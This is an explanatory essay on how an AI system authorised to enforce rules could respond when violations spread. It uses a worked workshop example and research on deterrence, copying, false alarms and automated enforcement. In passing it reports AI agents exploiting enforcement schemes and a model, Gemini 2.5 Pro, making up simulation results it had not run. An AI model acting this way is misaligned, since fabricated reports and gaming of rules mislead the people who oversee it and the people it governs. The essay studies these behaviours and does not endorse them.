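# How an AI administrator should respond when the people it governs start breaking rules

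## What is an AI administrator, and what can it do about broken rules?

An AI administrator is an AI system that an organisation has authorised to apply rules to people, with some power to monitor, warn, penalise or excuse them, or to change the conditions they act under. The governed are the people subject to the rules, and the operator is the organisation that authorised the system and answers for its decisions. A violation is any act that breaks a rule, even if the person had a good excuse. A sanction is a penalty the administrator imposes for a violation, such as a fine or a suspension.

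An administrator can handle violations one at a time while they are rare. Choosing a response gets harder when a growing number of people break the same rule. Strict penalties might stop the trend, or they might punish hundreds of people who are reacting sensibly to a badly made rule. Leniency might do no harm, but people might also conclude that the rule no longer counts. Human managers, police forces and tax offices have long faced this choice.

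Automated systems with some of these powers are already common. A survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, found that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, though not all such tools use AI. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), a philosophical essay on AI and power, describes how algorithms on online platforms scan posts and penalise harmful speech. Governments use automated systems to allocate welfare, and some of these, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, demanded repayments from people who owed nothing.

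### Advising and deciding

Many AI systems help with enforcement without being administrators. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a US federal body that studies how agencies work, gives two examples. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to pick out suspicious filings and possible insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with automating the choice of which facilities to inspect. These tools direct officials' attention. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) distinguishes more broadly between "copilots", which produce content on request, and "autopilots", which take actions. An AI that drafts a warning letter for a manager is a copilot, and one that sends the letter is an autopilot.

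In practice, whether an AI is an adviser or an administrator depends more on who settles the decision than on who signs it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. Lenders formally decided whether to grant a loan, but a poor score nearly always led to a refusal, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains. The court held that producing a score that a lender relies on heavily can itself count as an automated decision. The same reasoning applies when a manager approves every fine an AI recommends. Karanicolas similarly writes that human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful". A system that officially only advises may therefore be an administrator in fact, and how often people overrule it shows whether it is.

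A timer that fines everyone who leaves a car park late is not an AI administrator, because it has no choice to make. Lazar would call it a tool through which its owners exercise power. On Lazar's account, a system very likely holds power itself when it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. An AI administrator has to meet the first two conditions, but it can remain under its operator's control, as most operators would prefer. An AI that chooses between a warning and a fine is an administrator even if its operator can reverse the choice the same day.

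### Where the authority comes from

An AI administrator gets its authority from the operator. Kolt analyses AI agents through the law of agency, which covers one party (the agent) acting on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. Here the operator is the principal, so it can narrow or withdraw the AI's authority, and it can't shift the blame to the AI when the people the AI governs complain. For example, an AI called Luna manages a shop in San Francisco and hired its staff, but according to Fortune (2026) their formal employer is Andon Labs, the company that set Luna up. But Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) will work on systems that make decisions very quickly and in ways nobody can interpret. If that is right, operators will sometimes have to answer for decisions they did not understand when the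 AI made them.

European law already limits how much authority an operator can lend an AI administrator in one sector, platform work. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It applies to systems that "take or support" significant decisions about these workers, so it includes software that merely advises. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers have a right to an explanation and to a contact person who can discuss the facts with them, and the platform's human overseers must have the authority to override the software.

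Most of this is not yet in force. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to a count cited in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*).

An operator's permission also leaves open whether the arrangement is legitimate. Lazar argues that good ends (the "what") are not enough to justify power over people, and that it also matters how the power is used and who holds it. The "how" requires that like cases get like treatment, and that people can understand why a decision went against them and contest it. The "who" requires that the party in charge has a right to be, and the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more its authority should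 come from those people. A hobby club can reasonably appoint an AI to run its bookings after notifying members, but a welfare office needs much more than notice because its claimants can't go elsewhere.

### A workshop with 400 members

In an invented example, an AI runs a shared workshop for its owner, the operator. The workshop has 400 members, each with one booked session a week, and the rules require every session to end when its slot ends. The number of sessions that overrun has risen from about 20 a week to 120 in two months. The AI can message, fine or suspend members, and it can change the booking system.

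Overruns have risen from 5% of sessions to 30%. Each member has only one session a week, so 120 overruns in a week come from 120 different people, and a few habitual offenders can't account for the rise. The weekly totals don't show whether the same 120 people overrun every week or most members do so occasionally, or why they overrun.

The AI has eight kinds of response open to it:

| Response | Example in the workshop |
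|---|---|
| Prevent | Make the booking system refuse a job that usually takes longer than the slot |
| Monitor | Log when each session really ends, and do nothing further yet |
| Warn | Message a member who overran to say that the next overrun will bring a fine |
| Sanction | Fine a member for an overrun |
| Excuse | Record an overrun but waive the fine, because a machine had jammed |
| Repair the cause | Add changeover time between slots, if members are overrunning while they clean up |
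| Propose a rule change | Ask the owner to allow ten minutes' grace |
| Refer to a human | Pass a disputed suspension to the owner to decide |

Some of these need a little more explanation. Prevention means making a violation impossible, harder or less tempting before it happens. Software is unusually good at the "impossible" version. Lazar gives the example of Meta's virtual world, which puts a four-foot boundary around each avatar so that users cannot invade one another's space at all. Nobody has to be caught or punished. The drawback is that a hard limit allows no exceptions: if the workshop's machines cut out at the end of every slot, they would do so halfway through a delicate cut as well. (The workshop AI does not control the power supply, so it would have to ask the owner for that.)

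Sanctions instead work mainly through deterrence, which means discouraging violations by leading people to expect a sanction. Deterrence depends on certainty, which is how likely a violation is to bring a sanction, and severity, which is how heavy the sanction is. Automation increases certainty. Lazar describes car leases under which software disables the vehicle as soon as the driver misses a payment, where a lender once had to start an unreliable process of debt collection. This gives the lender more power over the driver even if the written penalty stays the same.

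Monitoring overrun times is probably a mild option. But Lazar counts surveillance as a harm in its own right, and the European Union's directive forbids platforms to use automated systems to process workers' private conversations or data on their emotional state. An AI that wanted to know why members overrun therefore could not assume that it may read whatever they write to each other.

Repairing a cause and proposing a rule change are similar, but they differ in who makes the decision. The workshop AI controls the booking system, so it can add changeover time without asking. The owner decides whether to change the rule about ending on time, so the AI can only propose a change. An administrator that quietly stopped applying a rule it thought foolish would be taking a power that nobody gave it.

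### Three policies

When violations spread, the administrator needs a default policy for ordinary violations as well as a response to each one. The eight responses combine into three broad policies.

Strict enforcement keeps the rule unchanged and acts on every violation the administrator can establish. It relies on monitoring, warnings and sanctions. In the workshop, it would now mean up to 120 warnings or fines a week. If the AI moved straight to suspensions, it could shut out three in ten members within a week. Hard prevention, such as cutting the power, is also a form of strict enforcement because it holds everyone to the rule as written.

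Tolerance means letting ordinary violations pass. The administrator excuses overruns as a class, perhaps up to some limit, and may keep monitoring them in case they start to do damage. Tolerance has to be a decision, so an AI that has failed to notice the rise from 20 to 120 is not being tolerant.

An administrator that fixes causes looks for whatever makes people overrun and changes it. It can repair conditions, propose a better rule, or prevent overruns by making compliance easier. This is the most demanding policy because it requires a correct diagnosis. For example, extra changeover time won't stop members who overrun because they have seen others get away with it, and it leaves everyone with less time at the machines.

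The AI can refer a case to a human under any of these policies. It could also combine them, for example by adding changeover time for everybody and still fining the member who stayed two hours into someone else's slot. The choice between policies matters most for the large group of people who overrun by a moderate amount for reasons the AI does not yet know.

### What kinds of evidence there are

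Little research directly examines AI administrators dealing with a rule violation that is spreading. The closest evidence comes from three bodies of work, which are not interchangeable.

The oldest research concerns people governed by people, in studies of policing, courts, taxes and workplaces. Its great advantage is that the governed are human, with human interests, memories and resentments. Its best-known finding on deterrence is that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. But human enforcers rarely achieve much certainty. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that in the Australian state of New South Wales, only about 30% of non-domestic assaults and 21% of thefts from a person lead to legal action within 90 days. A booking system that logs every finishing time could catch close to 100% of overruns, so findings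 from places where most offenders escape are an unreliable guide to its effects. They also can't show whether people would respond to a fine from a machine as they would to one from a supervisor they know.

Cases of people governed by automated systems supply the two things missing from the other evidence, real people and a machine in charge. They are the best source on what goes wrong in practice, including who gets penalised by mistake and whether appeals help. They are weaker evidence on cause and effect, because few operators run a comparison group and the cases that become public are disproportionately those that ended in scandal. Many of the systems were also much cruder than a current AI model. The OECD notes that management tools vary widely in sophistication, and a formula that could not weigh an excuse is a limited guide to how an administrator that can would perform.

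In the third body of work, the governed are AI agents. Experimenters can rerun the same simulated society and change one rule at a time, which nobody can do with a real town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did this with agents that all ran on Grok models and could punch, steal and set fire to buildings. Across 79 runs, they compared blocking crimes in advance with punishing them afterwards. The findings about humans only partly held for these agents. In four of five matched pairs of runs, there were fewer crimes when proof was more certain, but punishment had no visible effect on the agents that received it. In one of the four studies, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

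In that study one agent, whose prompt had set it on a criminal course, committed at least 86% of the crimes in every run, so the result doesn't show that fines don't work on workshop members. Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that AI agents "do not fear punishment, they may not remember it". (They also designed the enforcement technology they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published the data.) Results also differ between models. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking in simulated societies, describes an experiment in which agents could join an institution that punished free-riders or one that did not. Agents built on GPT-4o joined the institution that punished free-riders and cooperated, while agents trained for reasoning chose the other and exploited it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that even one model can give different outcomes on different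 runs, and that it may recognise a standard economic game from its training data.

Agent experiments are more useful for finding loopholes in a mechanism. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement schemes to gain an advantage over competitors, although nobody had trained or prompted them to. If an agent can use a scheme against its rivals, a person might be able to as well, and an operator would want to know that before applying the scheme to 400 people. Only evidence about people can show how many of the 400 would try.

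## Why does rule-breaking spread?

Rule-breaking can spread for several reasons. There may be more violations than the administrator can handle, so each violator is less likely to be sanctioned. People may copy one another. The rule may have become too burdensome or impossible to follow. Or people may have lost respect for whoever made it. Often more than one of these causes is present, and one can trigger another.

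### When violations outgrow enforcement

Enforcement capacity is the number of cases an administrator can properly establish and act on in a given time. Suppose the workshop AI can handle 30 overruns a week, because the owner wants to review each case before a fine goes out. The fine is $20. Staying late is worth about $8 to a member, who can finish a job without waiting for next week's session.

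At 20 overruns a week, the AI can fine everyone who overruns, so a member who stays late should expect to pay $20 for something worth $8. At 120 overruns, the AI can still fine only 30 people, so each has a 25% chance of a fine. The expected fine, meaning the chance of a fine multiplied by its size, drops to $5, which is less than the $8 that staying late is worth. This happens even though the rule and the $20 fine haven't changed and the AI is fining 10 more people a week.

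| Overruns a week | Chance of a fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | $20 |
| 30 | 100% | $20 |
| 50 | 60% | $12 |
| 75 | 40% | $8 |
| 100 | 30% | $6 |
| 120 | 25% | $5 |

Beyond 30 overruns, the expected fine is $20 × 30 divided by the number of overruns. The tipping point is 75 overruns, where the expected fine equals the $8 gain from staying late. Below 75, members who stay late lose on average, so they have a reason to stop. Above 75, they gain on average, and each extra overrun slightly lowers the expected fine for the next one.

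The workshop's weekly overruns can therefore settle at either of two levels. Suppose 20 overruns a week are accidents that no fine would prevent, and another 100 members would stay late whenever it paid. When there are 20 overruns, any of those 100 who stayed late would certainly be fined, so they leave on time and the number stays at 20. When there are 120, a member who left on time would give up $8 to avoid an expected fine of $5, so the number stays at 120. Overruns move from one level to the other only if something disrupts the pattern. For example, if the owner went on holiday for a month and no fines went out, overruns would rise and stay high after the owner came back.

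The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a blog post by the policy scholar Mark Kleiman, describes the same thing in a classroom. The same children with the same teacher can end up well behaved or badly behaved because of accidents at the start of the lesson. With Beau Kilmer, Kleiman showed that extra enforcement capacity can reduce the total amount of punishment as well as the number of violations, and that a temporary increase can have a lasting effect. Both results hold in the workshop. If the owner reviewed more than 48 cases a week, the expected fine at 120 overruns would rise above $8 and members would start to leave on time. Back at 20 overruns, the AI would issue 20 fines a week where it used to issue 30, and the owner could return to the old workload. (Concentrating the existing 30 cases on a few members at a time is another possible way down.)

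This result depends on some simplifying assumptions, including that the 100 members all gain about the same from staying late. If their gains were spread evenly between nothing and $16, still averaging $8, the high level would not last. At 120 overruns, the $5 expected fine would deter about 31 of them. That would raise the risk of a fine for the rest, more would drop out, and overruns would fall back to 20 without any extra effort from the AI. An administrator that sees violations rising therefore can't assume they will stay high unless it does more to stop them.

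The other assumption is that people know the odds and act on them. Tyler (2024), in a paper on deterrence, accepts that deterrence often reduces crime but argues that the public and policymakers overestimate how much. In one study of drug laws that Tyler cites, perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in people's drug use. Workshop members may be better informed than drug users, since they can ask each other who got fined last week. Still, many will never have compared the $5 with the $8, and the turning point in the number of overruns is unlikely to be exactly 75.

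### When detection is cheap and review is scarce

Human enforcers spend much of their capacity on finding violations, but the workshop's booking system logs every overrun at almost no cost. If the AI could also fine people on its own authority, its capacity would be practically unlimited. The expected fine would be $20 at 120 overruns just as at 20, and the tipping point would disappear. (So would the chance for anyone to notice that a member's machine had jammed.)

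But enforcement capacity depends on the slowest step. If the owner has to approve each fine and has time for only 30, the tipping point is still 75, even though every overrun is detected. The EU's directive on platform work requires a person to approve suspensions, which creates the same kind of bottleneck.

An operator might compromise by letting the AI issue every fine and reviewing only those that members contest. Suppose contesting is free, every fine is justified, and a contested fine lapses if the owner doesn't review it. The tipping point then moves from 75 overruns to 75 contested fines. If 40 of 120 members contest, the owner reviews 30 of the 40, and staying late still isn't worth the expected fine. If 100 contest, each has a 30% chance of paying, which makes the expected fine $6. Members would then have overloaded the system in a new way, perhaps without intending to. The operator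 could prevent this by making contested fines stand until somebody reviews them, but then members who did nothing wrong would be penalized while they waited.

Perfect detection with patchy enforcement may even deter people less than patchy detection. A driver who speeds past a police officer's usual spot can't be sure whether anyone was looking, while a member whose account page shows an overrun with no fine knows that it was detected and went unpunished.

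### Copying

People are also influenced by what others do, even when the risk of a sanction hasn't changed. The best-known evidence is *The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008), which reports six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In each one, the researchers arranged a public place so that passers-by could see or hear that others had broken a rule, then counted how many broke a different rule. A comparison group passed through the same place without signs of rule-breaking.

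| What others had visibly done | What the researchers counted | In order | In disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprayed graffiti beside a "no graffiti" sign | Littering a flyer left on one's bicycle | 33% | 69% |
| Locked bicycles to a fence against a police notice | Taking a forbidden short cut through the fence | 27% | 82% |
| Left shopping trolleys in a car park | Littering a flyer left on one's car | 30% | 58% |
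| Let off illegal firecrackers nearby | Littering a flyer left on one's bicycle | 52% | 80% |
| Sprayed graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 27% |
| Dropped litter around a mailbox | Stealing an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 25% |

Keizer and colleagues think deterrence can't explain this. Police in Groningen generally tolerate littering but not theft, so litter around a mailbox is weak evidence of whether a thief will be caught. They think people want to act appropriately, but also want to save effort and gain money. Seeing that others acted inappropriately weakens the first wish, and the other two then guide what people do. If they're right, the spread of one violation can make people less likely to follow unrelated rules.

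The effects are large for such small groups (between 44 and 77 people in each condition), and later work has found smaller ones. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, got similar results in Munich. Littering at two student dormitories rose from 35% to 54% when the researchers left rubbish in the bicycle park, although the messy condition came a week after the clean one and some students may have littered because a second flyer annoyed them. Pedestrians crossed on a red light 45% of the time when they saw others do it and 18% of the time otherwise, but only 29 people saw others cross. Theft of a letter rose from 13% to 20% near wrecked bicycles.

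Disorder raised theft from 10% to 21% when the letter visibly contained €5, but made no difference when it contained €100. Keuschnigg and Wolbring interpret disorder as a quick cue that nobody enforces the rules, which people rely on when little is at stake and set aside when the stakes justify careful thought. An $8 overrun is much closer to the €5 letter than to the €100 one.

A Seattle study did not reproduce the theft result. For a master's thesis, *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, Lanfear (2017) dropped letters containing $5 near mailboxes and recorded what 2,786 passers-by did. With litter and graffiti around, 1.8% stole the letter, compared with 1.6% without them. With only 47 thefts in all, the study could have missed a modest effect on theft, but probably not a doubling. Passers-by were less helpful amid the disorder, and the share who posted the letter fell from 10% to 6%. *Revisiting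 Broken Windows* (Volker 2017), the largest replication, covered 12,528 people in 84 experiments across 33 neighbourhoods. It found that disorder affects behaviour, but less than the original experiments suggested, and that the size of the effect depends on the person and the neighbourhood.

These experiments grew out of the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible disorder leads to crime and which has inspired police crackdowns on minor offences. Northeastern University (2019) announced that its own researchers had found that, contrary to the theory, disorder in neighbourhoods does not cause people to break the law. This is a strong reason to doubt that overruns in the workshop will lead to stolen tools, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will lead to more overruns. A member who watches three people work past the end of their slots has seen others break the same rule they are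 about to break, which is more specific information than they would get from seeing graffiti.

Copying can help the administrator too. *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2013) reports three further experiments on helping behaviour, in which people behaved best after seeing someone put disorder right, better even than when everything had been in order all along. Volker found smaller effects when repeating experiments from both this study and the 2008 one. A member who sees someone stop mid-job and hand over the machine may take more notice than one who arrives to find it free.

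### Do people follow a rule that comes from an AI?

None of the disorder experiments involved an AI. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people care who set a rule. Each of the 977 American participants saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen, with one disappearing every second. They could press a button at any time and keep what was left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds, so following it cost $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. The researchers told about half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest that another participant had.

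In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% waited, compared with 63.9% in the human group. These rates are in line with earlier work on rules set by people. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) found that 55% to 70% of participants followed an arbitrary, costly rule, and attributes this partly to respect for rules as such and partly to social expectations.

Suri and colleagues then asked participants what they would do depending on how others behaved, with money at stake. In the ChatGPT group, 66% would follow the rule if more than 80% of others did, but only 44% would if 20% or fewer did. Disapproval had a somewhat stronger effect, with 74% complying if nearly everyone disapproved of violations and 44% if hardly anyone did. The pattern was similar when a human had set the rule. In the ChatGPT group, about 30% would comply whatever others did, and about 20% would never comply.

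Copying of this strength increases rule-breaking, but not to the point where nearly everyone does it. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* (2014) treats crime rather like an epidemic, with a threshold beyond which a population moves from a low-crime state to a high-crime one. The coins answers don't imply such a threshold. If people responded to each other round after round as they said they would, compliance would drift to a little over half, whether it started near zero or near 100%. Two separate self-sustaining levels of compliance would require another cause, such as overstretched enforcement.

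The coins task also provides very little evidence about how people respond to an AI that punishes. It lasted 20 seconds and each person did it once. ChatGPT had little involvement in the rule. The researchers had asked a version of it 100 times whether it would impose the rule, and it agreed 45 times. It didn't watch anyone and had no power to fine them. The result is good evidence that people don't dismiss a rule just because it is attributed to an AI. But it can't show whether they would keep following the AI's rules after it had fined them, especially if the fine was a mistake. It also can't show whether a fine from an AI bothers people more or less than one from a person, or how people behave after they have had months to learn what the AI overlooks.

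### Rules that cost too much to follow

Sometimes people break a rule more often because following it has become harder. Suppose the workshop's main saw slows down, so leaving on time means abandoning a half-cut piece of wood. If this raises the gain from staying late from $8 to $15, the tipping point falls from 75 overruns to 40. If it raises the gain above $20, members will stay late even when every overrun brings a fine, so the fine no longer deters them and becomes a charge for using a slow saw.

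Heavier penalties may have little effect on people in serious need. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (2023) describes games in which players could cooperate, work alone or steal from each other, and in which falling below a threshold of points represented desperation. The theory behind the games predicts that the severity of punishment makes no difference to people below the threshold. Players below it did steal more, but in one of the studies there was only weak evidence that the cause was desperation rather than simply losing points. The evidence was clearer that players who saw stealing trusted others less, and that players with less trust were more inclined to work alone. So rule-breaking that starts with hardship can also reduce cooperation among people who aren't in need.

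### Losing respect for the rule-maker

Most enforcement depends on many people never trying to break the rules. Huckfeldt (1989), in a study of noncompliance, points out that unpopular laws differ from others in how much resistance they provoke, whether the conduct they forbid is serious or trivial. Political systems need widespread compliance, and much of it is voluntary. In the workshop, 280 of the 400 members leave on time without thinking about fines, so the calculations so far have left them out. If the owner lost their goodwill and 100 of them became willing to stay late for $8, overruns could reach 220. The expected fine would then be under $3, and the owner would have to review 88 cases a week to bring it back up to $8, instead of the 48 that would have been enough before.

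We know less about how easily goodwill disappears. In *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to follow rules set by supporters of their own party or the opposing one. Compliance stayed between 52% and 58% whoever set the rule. People who felt colder towards the rule-setter complied less, but the drop was limited and the coldness may not have caused it. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment likewise felt less close to ChatGPT than to another person, but followed its rule as often as the person's. Nobody enforced the rules in either experiment, so neither tested the effect of unfair treatment, which is the most likely way for an administrator to lose respect.

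### When the original cause has gone

Rule-breaking may persist for a different reason than the one that started it. Suppose the saw slows down so badly that 60 of the 100 willing members stay late regardless of the fine. With the usual 20 accidents, there are now 80 overruns a week. The expected fine drops to $7.50, so the other 40, who never use the saw, start staying late because their $8 gain now exceeds the fine, and overruns reach 120. The owner then repairs the saw, and everyone's gain from staying late is $8 again. But the expected fine is still $5, so nobody has a reason to stop, and by now staying late looks normal. Repairing the saw in the first week might have been enough. After two months, the AI would have to repair it and also convince 100 people that the rule applies again.

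## What should the administrator find out first?

When violations seem to be rising, the administrator should ask four questions in order. Is the rise real, or has recording improved? Did each suspected person break the rule? Are the violators few or many? Why did they do it? A wrong answer to an early question makes the later answers unreliable. If 100 of the 120 people recorded as overrunning actually left on time, there is no point in asking why all 120 overran.

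The administrator should act on some dangers before it investigates. If members were staying late to use a saw with a broken guard, the workshop AI should ask the owner to shut the saw down at once and investigate afterwards. This precaution penalises nobody, so the AI can ask for it without knowing who was at fault.

### Is the rise real?

The number of recorded violations depends on how many people break the rule and how thoroughly violations are recorded. The UK Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) reports that police recorded 10% more robberies in the year to March 2026 than in the year before, even though robberies of personal property fell by 9%. The total rose mainly because the police had got better at recording robberies of businesses.

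The Office for National Statistics (ONS) calls police records "better indicators of police activity than crime trends". For many crimes, it prefers a survey that asks people what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police. Respondents had reported only about 36% of incidents to the police, excluding fraud and computer misuse. Surveys can also mislead. The share of people who said they had experienced or witnessed anti-social behaviour rose from 35.5% to 40.9%, partly because the questions changed.

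The workshop AI should first check whether the way sessions are recorded changed during the two months. For example, a software update may have moved the recorded end of a session from when the machine stops to when the member leaves the building. The AI can then look at something the update didn't affect, such as how late the next sessions start. If late starts have also become more common, the rise is probably real.

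Complaints are a poor measure of how common a violation is. In *Reducing the Risk of Policy Failure*, a report for the OECD, Parker (2000) observes that governments often step up enforcement when isolated cases reach the national newspapers, even if nobody knows how common the violation is. Press attention can also reveal a problem that officials had missed, so a burst of complaints is a good reason to count violations.

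### Did this person do it?

So far we have assumed that the workshop's log is accurate. Suppose instead that the AI relies on a sensor that flags 90% of real overruns but also 5% of the sessions that ended on time. With 400 sessions a week, the results depend heavily on how common overruns are.

| | 20 overruns | 120 overruns |
|---|---|---|
| Real overruns flagged | 18 | 108 |
| Sessions that ended on time | 380 | 280 |
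| On-time sessions flagged by mistake | 19 | 14 |
| Total flagged | 37 | 122 |
| Innocent share of those flagged | 51% | 11% |

The sensor is equally accurate in both columns. But when overruns are rare, there are far more chances for a false alarm than for a correct one, so an AI that fined everyone the sensor flagged would fine more innocent members than guilty ones. At 120 overruns, a flag is much stronger evidence, although the AI would still wrongly fine 14 people a week.

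The AI therefore has to know whether the rise is real before it judges individuals. A faulty sensor could also produce 122 flags. If there were still only 20 overruns but the false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to about 27%, the sensor would flag 18 guilty members and 104 innocent ones. The owner could find out which had happened by checking 30 randomly chosen flagged sessions against the door camera. About 3 of the 30 would be false alarms if the rise were real, and about 26 if the sensor were faulty.

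A second check on each person helps a lot if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the AI fined members only when another sensor, with the same error rates, also flagged them. With 20 overruns, the AI would then fine about 16 guilty people and 1 innocent one. But if both sensors go wrong whenever the next member starts the machine early, the second sensor prevents almost no wrongful fines.

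The Australian Catholic University ran into this problem with software that estimates how much of a student's essay an AI wrote. According to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), the university registered nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university says these figures are substantially overstated. It also says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case that rested on the software alone. But Bergin obtained emails and documents indicating that staff regularly relied on the software's report alone, and students said they had to prove their innocence. Staff asked some of them for their internet search histories. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her.

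We can't calculate the software's false-alarm rate from the quarter of cases that the university dismissed, because it may have cleared some guilty students and found some innocent ones guilty. But the case does show a flag shifting the burden of proof onto the accused, as also happened in benefit systems that made wrongful accusations. Even an investigation that ends well is a burden. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes the experiences of students who had been through one, though only 22 of them. A flag should therefore prompt the administrator to look for other evidence before asking the person to explain anything.

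Current AI models can do the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models update probabilities correctly as evidence comes in, using a guessing game about animals and invented puzzles about proteins. Models did badly when they had to answer without reasoning first, but with reasoning turned on they got almost exact answers to the simpler protein puzzles. On harder ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it had not run, but did well once it could run code. The sensor calculation is easier than any of these. However, the protein puzzles included all the necessary probabilities, and a workshop AI would have to find out for itself that the false-alarm rate is 5%.

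The owner who approves the fines also needs to understand the result. People tend to neglect how rare something is when they judge evidence for it. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on biases in language models, cites earlier findings that both people and models make this mistake less often when they see counts instead of percentages. So "19 of these 37 members probably left on time" is a better warning than "the sensor has a 5% false-alarm rate".

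### Are the violators few or many?

A few people often commit much of the crime. Among boys born in Philadelphia in 1945, 6% accounted for about half of all police contacts, and in the town simulated by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, a single agent committed most of the crimes. Each workshop member has only one session a week, so the AI has to compare names across weeks to find out whether a few members also account for most of the overruns.

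Suppose there are 120 overruns a week for four weeks. If the same people overrun every time, the AI's list of everyone who overran will have 120 names. If all 400 members have the same 30% chance of overrunning each week, the list will have about 304 names, and only about three people will have overrun all four times. The real figure will probably fall between 120 and 304. The closer it is to 120, the more reason the AI has to look for something those members have in common rather than something that changed for everybody. Members who overrun repeatedly may simply be the ones who use the slow saw, so repetition doesn't prove bad intent.

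False alarms make a violation look more widespread than it is. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the sensor would flag about 160 of the 400 members at least once in ten weeks even if nobody ever overran. The AI should look at how often the sensor flags each member, not just whether it ever has.

Asking members how many others break the rule is unlikely to help. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,090 participants, who consistently and substantially overestimated how many users did so. A member who complains that everyone stays late may have seen the same three people several times. Since people partly copy what they think others do, overestimating how many members stay late could also lead to more overruns.

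### Not knowing, not being able, not being willing

According to Parker, people comply with a rule only if they know and understand it, are able to follow it, and are willing to. A fine directly affects only willingness, so an administrator that fines everyone who breaks a rule is assuming that they were all unwilling to follow it.

| Cause | Example in the workshop | Likely pattern | First response |
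|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | New members think cleaning up comes after the slot | Overruns are common among recent joiners and stop after a message | Explain the rule |
| Not being able | A session started late because the one before it overran | Overruns follow late starts or involve one machine | Change the conditions |
| Not being willing | A member would rather finish the job | Overruns are common among experienced members when fines are unlikely | Persuade, reward or sanction |

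Ignorance of a rule can be more common than rule-makers expect. From 1992, Norway required every employer to have a control system for environment, health and safety. Parker cites a 1994 evaluation of 100 top managers, in which 43% of those at small and medium-sized firms had never heard of the requirement, compared with 6% at large firms. Penalties at that point would have fallen on many managers who didn't know the rule existed.

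One member's violation can leave others unable to comply. If one member finishes ten minutes late, the next starts ten minutes late, needs the full slot and also finishes late, and so on until there is a gap in the bookings. The log might then contain six violations, but only the first was a choice. An AI that fined all six members would punish five of them for a delay someone else caused.

The boundary between being unable and being unwilling to comply is blurry. Parker treats high costs as a reason for unwillingness, but cites a World Bank study in which the owners of very small firms in Mexico faced regulatory costs of 17% of their revenue. Many of them avoided rules by having no paid staff or no fixed address. Similarly, a workshop member can always leave on time, but may have to ruin an expensive piece of wood to do so. People can also have several motives at once. The book *Regulatory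 Theory* includes 14 questions for finding out why people do or don't comply, covering their economic, social and moral motives as well as their capacities.

The AI can ask members why they overran, and it will get more honest answers if it asks before any fine is at stake. An anonymous survey of 50 members might reveal in a day that the saw is slow, whereas a member contesting a $20 fine has a reason to look for an excuse.

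### Four kinds of deliberate violation

Some people know the rule, could follow it, and break it anyway. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides such violations, whether by AI agents or people, into four types, each with its own response.

| Type | Example from the paper | Sanction? | Further response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds to arrive sooner | Yes | Review whether monitoring is good enough |
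| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | No | Record the violation and keep the rule |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images of breasts because they want the platform to change its rule | Yes | Record the protest and consider changing the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that rich people can ignore fines | Yes | Ignore it when reforming the rule, but review the sanction |

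In the workshop, staying late to put out smouldering sawdust is a justified exception. If someone stays late, announces that the slots are too short and pays the fine without complaint, that is civil disobedience.

The administrator first looks for a valid justification that its policy allows it to accept. Next it looks for a valid excuse, meaning that the violation was unintentional. An excuse usually earns a milder response. It then looks for an open protest by someone willing to accept the sanction, and after that for signs of trolling, such as boasting and repeated provocation. It treats every remaining case as a direct violation, so an unproved reason gets the same treatment as no reason. This stops people from escaping fines with empty claims, but a member whose machine jammed without leaving a trace pays the same fine as one who just kept working.

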